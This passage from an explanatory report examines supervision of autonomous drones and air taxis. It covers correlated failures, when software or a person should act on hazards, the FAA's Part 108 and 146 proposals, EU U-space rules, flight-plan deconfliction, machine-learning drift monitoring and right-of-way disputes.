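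All of these figures assume independence, and several ordinary problems break that assumption. A line of storms can block the route for every aircraft on it. Strong headwinds drain all their batteries faster than planned. If the ground station loses its radio link, the supervisor loses contact with every aircraft at once and can't help any of them. A fault in the fleet's shared software can appear on several aircraft within minutes, as it did on Amazon's two drones.

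The next table keeps each aircraft's trouble at 10 percent of the time but lets a shared problem cause part of it.

| Time with a shared problem | Two or more need help | All three need help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared problem that occurs 1 percent of the time barely changes the middle column, but it makes the worst case more than ten times as common. An operator who tested only single failures, or counted how often two overlapped, could miss this increase. Pooling doesn't help much, because in the same storm every colleague also has three aircraft in trouble.

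In November 2026, a network fault at the FAA grounded flights across the United States, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). Holding aircraft on the ground is fairly safe, and each airliner has its own crew. But if a similar fault closed the destinations of air taxis already in flight, a supervisor might have to find three landing places at once, while other supervisors asked the same controllers for landing places too.

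Automation can help when one problem affects several aircraft, because software can replan their flights in parallel. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) tested this with sudden airspace closures that forced several delivery drones to reroute at once. With automated support, people responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported a significantly lower workload. They nearly always avoided the closed area even without the support, so in that test it mainly saved time and effort. It would matter more with a larger fleet or less warning.

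### Should a person confirm each response?

One side wants the software to recommend and a person to decide. The best evidence for this comes from automated responses that went wrong, such as a drone cutting its motors because a sensor falsely reported a landing. A supervisor may also know things the software doesn't, such as what a controller has just said on the radio. Prinzel, Krois and colleagues write in *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* that safety data "will always arguably be managed by human decision-makers". They still expect people and machines to share the work, and warn that this may create new burdens. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants also wanted human checks for safety.

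Others argue that people are too slow. Adams and colleagues describe Wing's drones as able to respond quickly and predictably without human help, and the Flight Safety Foundation's roadmap forecasts routine interventions without approval. About 70 percent of the pilots in an experiment by Monk and colleagues said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat needed immediate action.

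Specifying the hazard resolves much of this disagreement. A person can confirm a response only if there is enough time to finish other work, understand the alert, send the command and let the aircraft maneuver. In the table, the response times for traffic alerts come from Monk and colleagues, and the last column is a judgment based on those times.

| Hazard | Time available | Time a person needs | Who should act |
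|---|---|---|---|
| Building 50 feet ahead at 10 meters per second | 1.5 s | Several seconds | Software |
| Urgent traffic alert | Up to 25 s | 9–11 s, plus the maneuver | Software, unless the person has already acted |
| Earlier traffic alert | 25–55 s | 16–20 s, or about 30 s for the second of two | Person, with software as a backup |
| Low battery | A few minutes | Perhaps a minute | Person, with a landing site already suggested |
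| Storm forecast on the route | Often half an hour or more | A few minutes | Person |
| Lost radio link | Depends on the flight | No command can get through | Software, following a plan made in advance |

These response times came from pilots who were expecting conflicts. Tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged up to 204 seconds, so response times on a quiet evening shift could be much longer.

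Whether a supervisor can respond in time also depends on the number of aircraft. Suppose an early traffic alert leaves 50 seconds, the supervisor needs 19 to respond and the aircraft needs 10 to turn. That leaves 21 seconds to spare. If the supervisor is in the middle of radio work, the average wait in Saephan and Sadler's model is 6 seconds with four aircraft but 56 with twelve, far more than the time available. A supervisor can drop a routine call to answer an alarm, but not a call about another emergency. An operator that wants a person to approve such maneuvers therefore has to limit the number of aircraft each person supervises, regardless of the legal limit.

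Software can also speed up confirmation by loading a recommended maneuver so that the pilot only has to approve it. Pilots told Monk and colleagues that they would like this feature, and earlier research had found that it shortens response times. But a supervisor who has accepted 500 good recommendations in a row may approve the next one out of habit, without checking it. The approval step would then still delay the maneuver while providing little of the protection it was meant to add.

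In another arrangement, the software acts unless the supervisor objects within a few seconds. This suits a small turn away from traffic, which does little harm if the alert was false. It would be a bad way to approve an emergency landing in a crowded area, because the landing would go ahead even if the supervisor was too busy with another aircraft to respond.

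## Rules that require monitoring during operations

US law has required collision avoidance systems on large aircraft for decades, but it has no general rule for monitoring drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Companies fly this way under individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing most of these with two sets of rules, Part 108 for operators and manufacturers and Part 146 for companies that supply them with traffic data. The European Union's binding rules, called U-space, have applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member country has designated.

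The US rules are not final. The FAA sent its final text of Part 108 to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the review was still going on the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Nobody outside the government has seen the final text, so the US requirements below are those of the 2025 proposal and may have changed.

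### Keeping two flight plans apart

Both systems work in much the same way. Before takeoff, the operator describes the flight as a chain of four-dimensional volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start time and an end time. Software compares these with the volumes other operators have filed. If two overlap, one operator changes its plan. This step is called strategic deconfliction. During the flight, conformance monitoring checks that the drone stays inside its volumes and warns others if it doesn't.

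Two volumes conflict only if they overlap on the map, in altitude and in time. If the first lasts from s₁ to e₁ and the second from s₂ to e₂, they overlap in time when

max(s₁, s₂) < min(e₁, e₂)

In words, the later start comes before the earlier end. The same test works for altitude, with floors and ceilings in place of times.

Suppose two companies' drones will cross the same town square on a Friday evening. Drone A is carrying dinner and filed its plan first. Drone B is carrying a prescription.

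| | Altitude over the square | Time over the square |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 150–250 feet | 18:02:00–18:05:00 |
| Drone B, first plan | 200–300 feet | 18:04:00–18:07:00 |
| Drone B, revised plan | 200–300 feet | 18:05:30–18:08:30 |

B's first plan overlaps A's by a minute and 50 feet, so B's operator has to change it. Leaving 90 seconds later puts a 30-second gap between the two. B could instead have kept its departure time and crossed at 260 to 360 feet.

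Suppose A meets a headwind and is still over the square at 18:05:00. It is on its route and at the right altitude, but its time there has ended, so the monitor sends an alert. If the alert takes five seconds to reach B's operator, B is then 25 seconds from the square, or 375 meters at 15 meters per second, and can hover until A leaves. If B's time had started as soon as A's ended, B would already have been in the square when the alert arrived.

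Larger volumes produce fewer alerts but use up more airspace. At one altitude, 20 drones can cross the square in an hour if each reserves it for three minutes, but only 15 can if each reserves it for four. *FAA Part 146*, Smith's account of an industry meeting about the proposal, describes a worry that monitors will flag deviations of a few inches and that operators will reserve more than they need to avoid these nuisance alerts.

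### What the FAA proposed for separating flights

According to *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, a reading of the FAA's proposal by the technology consultancy TTP, operators would need both strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring only in controlled airspace and over land in population Category 3 or above. The categories run from 1, for nearly empty land, to 5, for the centers of large cities.

The FAA is less strict in quiet areas because of a MITRE estimate of how often aircraft would collide in uncontrolled airspace with no safeguards. MITRE estimated about one collision per 10,000 flight hours in dense traffic and one per million in sparse traffic. At those rates, drones that together fly 400 hours a day would have a collision about every 25 days in dense traffic and every seven years in sparse traffic.

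The FAA warns that an unreliable radio link weakens both safeguards, because nobody can check a drone without receiving its position, and rural links are often poor.

Conformance monitoring would alert an operator when its drone was flying abnormally. DroneLife notes that the proposal also provides for sending these alerts to others in the same airspace. In the example, the alert to others protects drone B.

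### Data providers, reports and fleet sizes

The companies that compare the plans would be called automated data service providers. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the FAA justifies regulating them on the grounds that flight beyond visual line of sight is "predicated on the fidelity and assurance of the data". The agency would certify each company and then separately authorize each service the company offers. An operator could also act as its own provider.

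It is less clear which companies Part 146 covers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FAA to confirm that Part 146 applies only to certified providers and not, for instance, to a wireless company that supplies their connection.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists what operators would have to report:

- flight hours for each drone;
- unplanned or precautionary landings, and any loss of control or communication;
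- malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorized area;
- failure of an automated data service;
- security breaches that cause a loss of control, and unauthorized access to facilities, networks or data;
- any operation that does more than $500 of damage to property.

Operators would also keep a record of every flight, including its path, altitudes and landing places, and of any mechanical problems. Providers would keep their test data and a history of software revisions. These records would be used in the slow cycle of safety review and would partly make up for the lack of crew reports. The fact sheet doesn't list close passes between aircraft among the events to report, although close passes were the main warning before the Washington collision.

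The proposal has two separate limits on numbers of aircraft, which are easy to confuse. The first is the size of an operator's fleet. An operator with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have only so many active drones, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) sets out:

| Operation | Active drones | Maximum weight | Highest population category |
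|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 pounds | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 pounds | 2 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 pounds | 3 |
| Public-interest work under a government contract | 25 | 110 pounds | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 pounds | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 pounds | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 pounds | 3 |

A delivery company that wanted to add a 101st active drone or fly over a denser area would need an operating certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and requires a safety management system. Active drones are those listed as in use on the permit application, so a company with 100 active drones might have only 30 in the air.

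The second limit concerns how many drones one person may supervise, and here the FAA proposed no number. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, cites section 108.210(b), under which a flight coordinator may not have more aircraft than he or she can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge each request to fly several at once. Given how much the workable number varied between experiments with delivery drones and with air taxis, a single ratio would have been hard to defend. The drawback is that an operator has to prove its number for emergencies, including those that affect many drones at the same time, and there is little published evidence to do it with. (Part 108 would not cover air taxis, because it doesn't allow drones to carry people.)

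### U-space in the European Union

The EU's Regulation 2021/664 begins with the airspace. A member country assesses the risks in a particular area and may then designate it as U-space. Inside it, drone operators must use four services from a certified provider:

- *Network identification* shares each drone's identity and position throughout the flight.
- *Geo-awareness* supplies the current airspace limits and restrictions.
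- *Flight authorization* compares the plan with others, approves it and sets how far the drone may deviate from it.
- *Traffic information* tells the operator about other aircraft nearby, with or without a pilot.

When two plans of equal priority conflict, the one filed first stands. Emergency flights take priority over ordinary ones. The provider must keep checking approved plans against new restrictions and new information about crewed traffic, and change or withdraw an approval if necessary. For example, the provider could approve a three o'clock flight at noon, then withdraw the approval at two because a rescue helicopter needs the area.

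Beyond these four services, each country decides whether to require conformance monitoring and a weather service in each area it designates. Where conformance monitoring is required, the provider must alert the operator when a drone exceeds its permitted deviation, as well as nearby drone operators, other providers in the area and the air traffic control unit concerned. Where it isn't, other operators can still see the drone through the traffic information service, but they have to notice for themselves that it has strayed. This looks like a weak point in the regulation, because pilots in the experiments missed whatever came without an alarm.

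| | US proposal | EU U-space |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Final text under review, not in force | Binding since January 2023 |
| Where it applies | Controlled airspace, and land in Category 3 or above | Designated U-space airspace only |
| Comparing flight plans | Required there | Required there |
| Conformance monitoring | Required there | Only if the country requires it |
| Drones outside the system | Those flown under other rules, such as small drones within sight | Mainly the lightest drones and those of model clubs |
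| Crewed aircraft outside air traffic control | May lose right of way if they don't broadcast | Must make their position electronically visible |

The European rules are stricter about who takes part, but they cover much less airspace than one might expect of rules that took effect in 2023. Countries have been slow to designate U-space areas, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, certified its first U-space service provider only in 2025. Outside the designated areas, drone operators have no duty to use any of these services.

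### Shared delivery airspace around Dallas

The United States has more experience with live operations, although it has no final rule. In July 2024 the FAA allowed two drone delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace around Dallas, using their own traffic management services to keep the flights apart.

The FAA reviews such services one at a time. Its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a form for these reviews, requires a test report from an accepted automated test system for any service that detects conflicts between plans or monitors conformance. Reviewers accept a mixture of simulation and flight data and don't expect detailed results. The review can show that one company's software finds a conflict with another's plan and reports it correctly, but it provides little evidence of how often real flights leave their volumes.

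Few figures from live use have been published. Participants at the meeting Smith describes said that nearly 2,000 operations a day already rely on services of this kind. Neither the FAA nor the companies appear to have published how many flights have used the shared Dallas airspace, how many plans overlapped, how many flights left their volumes, or how close any two drones came to each other. The last three figures would show whether the system works there.

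At 2,000 flights a day, a year without a collision would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true collision rate was below about one in 240,000 flights. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that deconfliction had prevented any collisions, because most of those drones may never have come near another company's. The number of overlapping flight plans would be more useful, since it would give some idea of how many close encounters the software had prevented.

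Deconfliction also covers only one of the dangers delivery drones face. Most of Amazon's recent accidents involved cranes, cables, buildings or a drone's own sensors, and comparing flight plans would not have prevented any of those.

### Machine learning after approval

A drone may follow its approved plan exactly while its onboard software's performance declines. This is a particular concern with machine learning, because engineers can't fully predict how a program trained on examples will behave in conditions the examples didn't cover. EASA and the FAA have each published a non-binding document on the subject.

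EASA published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and formally proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Under the concept paper, the developer should decide before approval which data the system will record in service, both to track its safety and to explain its behavior after an incident. The system should check that its inputs stay within the conditions for which it was approved. In what EASA calls continuous safety assessment, the developer should also set measures, targets and thresholds in advance, then use the recorded data to keep testing whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

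Such an assessment should catch drift, a growing difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in service. Suppose a drone uses camera software to find clear landing spots. Snow appeared in 2 percent of the software's training images, but it appears in 30 percent of the images from the drone's first winter in a northern city. Monitoring software can detect this change within days, without checking whether any landing spot was wrong.

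A change in performance takes longer to find, and someone has to review recordings of the landings to find it. If the approval assumed two missed obstacles in 1,000 landings and the reviewer finds nine, the chance of nine or more at the original error rate is about one in 4,000, so something has probably changed.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing during service. The FAA can assess a fixed version much as it assesses other software, then assess each new version when it arrives. For a system that keeps learning, assurance would have to continue during operation, and the roadmap leaves the methods to later work. The roadmap is a plan for developing policy and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

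Even when EASA adopts guidance of this kind, a company may usually propose another way to meet the underlying rule. The EU's binding AI Act leaves aircraft certification mostly to aviation law, but requires the European Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. For now, manufacturers' firm duties are the general ones to report dangerous failures and keep their designs safe in service, whether or not the fault lies in a neural network. Part 108 would place similar duties on drone manufacturers, who would have to keep safety data from operation and a record of each configuration. The record would at least let an investigator establish which version of a program a drone was running.

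### Who pays for the monitoring

Operators' most common complaint is cost. NBAA (2025) told the FAA that the reporting and manual requirements were excessive for low-risk work, and that fleet size was an ineffective test that "seems random". It gave the example of a company that inspects towers on its own land with 30 drones. The company would need a full certificate because it exceeds the 25-drone limit, even though its flights endanger hardly anyone else. Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* predicts that the burden will push small operators onto large companies' platforms or out of the market.

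The proposal aims to make permits quick to obtain, would not require traditional airworthiness certificates for drones, and would let operators provide their own data services. The last option will mostly help large companies, because a firm with five drones is unlikely to write and certify its own traffic software. Some participants at Smith's meeting expected competition to keep prices low for everyone else, which is plausible but untested.

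### Aircraft that don't take part

The larger dispute is over right of way between drones and crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. A crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would generally have to give way to the drone, except in the controlled airspace around busier airports, during takeoff and landing, or over Category 5 areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026).

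AOPA, which represents private pilots, objects to the proposal because it thinks drones should be able to detect and avoid every aircraft everywhere. Under the proposal, drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in that busier controlled airspace and over Category 5 areas. TTP estimates that these cover about 4 percent of the country's populated area and 17 percent of its people. The airline pilots' union ALPA also opposed shifting any responsibility onto crewed aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Wing took the other side because sensors for detecting non-broadcasting aircraft add weight and complexity that it thinks some flights don't need.

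The main question is who should carry the equipment. A pilot can install a transmitter once, while a delivery company would have to put a sensor on every drone. But pilots of small airplanes were using the airspace before drones were, and they get little from the arrangement. The best argument against the proposed rule, regardless of cost, is that a pilot can't easily see a small drone in time to give way to it.

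The FAA considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast but decided against it because of the cost and burden. In January 2026 it reopened the question for two weeks and asked about cheap portable transmitters. It also noted that commenters who opposed new equipment for crewed aircraft had offered no solutions to the practical problems others had raised with requiring drones to detect those aircraft. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

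One question the FAA asked in January was whether these transmitters can alert the pilot when they aren't working. Wrong settings kept the Black Hawk in the Washington collision from broadcasting. A pilot in that situation would expect drones to give way and would not know that they couldn't detect the aircraft.

### Private companies and safety data

Flight plans are commercially sensitive because a competitor who could read all of a delivery company's plans would learn where its customers live and when they order. The system that US companies use limits this exposure by keeping a shared index of which provider has a flight in an area. The providers then exchange the details directly, so no single database holds everyone's full plans. Providers still have to reveal the volumes of airspace that might conflict, and a rival with many flights in the same suburb could infer a lot from those.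 Private pilots have a similar concern, and the FAA asked whether portable transmitters could keep them anonymous.

The opposite objection is that too little of the data would be public. In AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025), ten aviation groups and businesses asked for audits of data providers, a ban on conflicts of interest, and public access to the incident data behind the proposal. They also asked for a database of authorized drone operations that pilots can check before a flight. Others at the industry meeting feared the FAA was privatizing part of air traffic control, and were told that providers supply data and don't control aircraft. The FAA would also have to approve each provider, and Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* notes that providers would have cybersecurity duties like those of operators and manufacturers.

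A delivery company that acts as its own provider would have a conflict of interest, because it would decide how sensitive its monitor is and hold the record of its own deviations. An audit could check the settings. But someone would have to combine two companies' records to find out how often their drones pass too close together, and the FAA's fact sheet doesn't assign that job to anyone.
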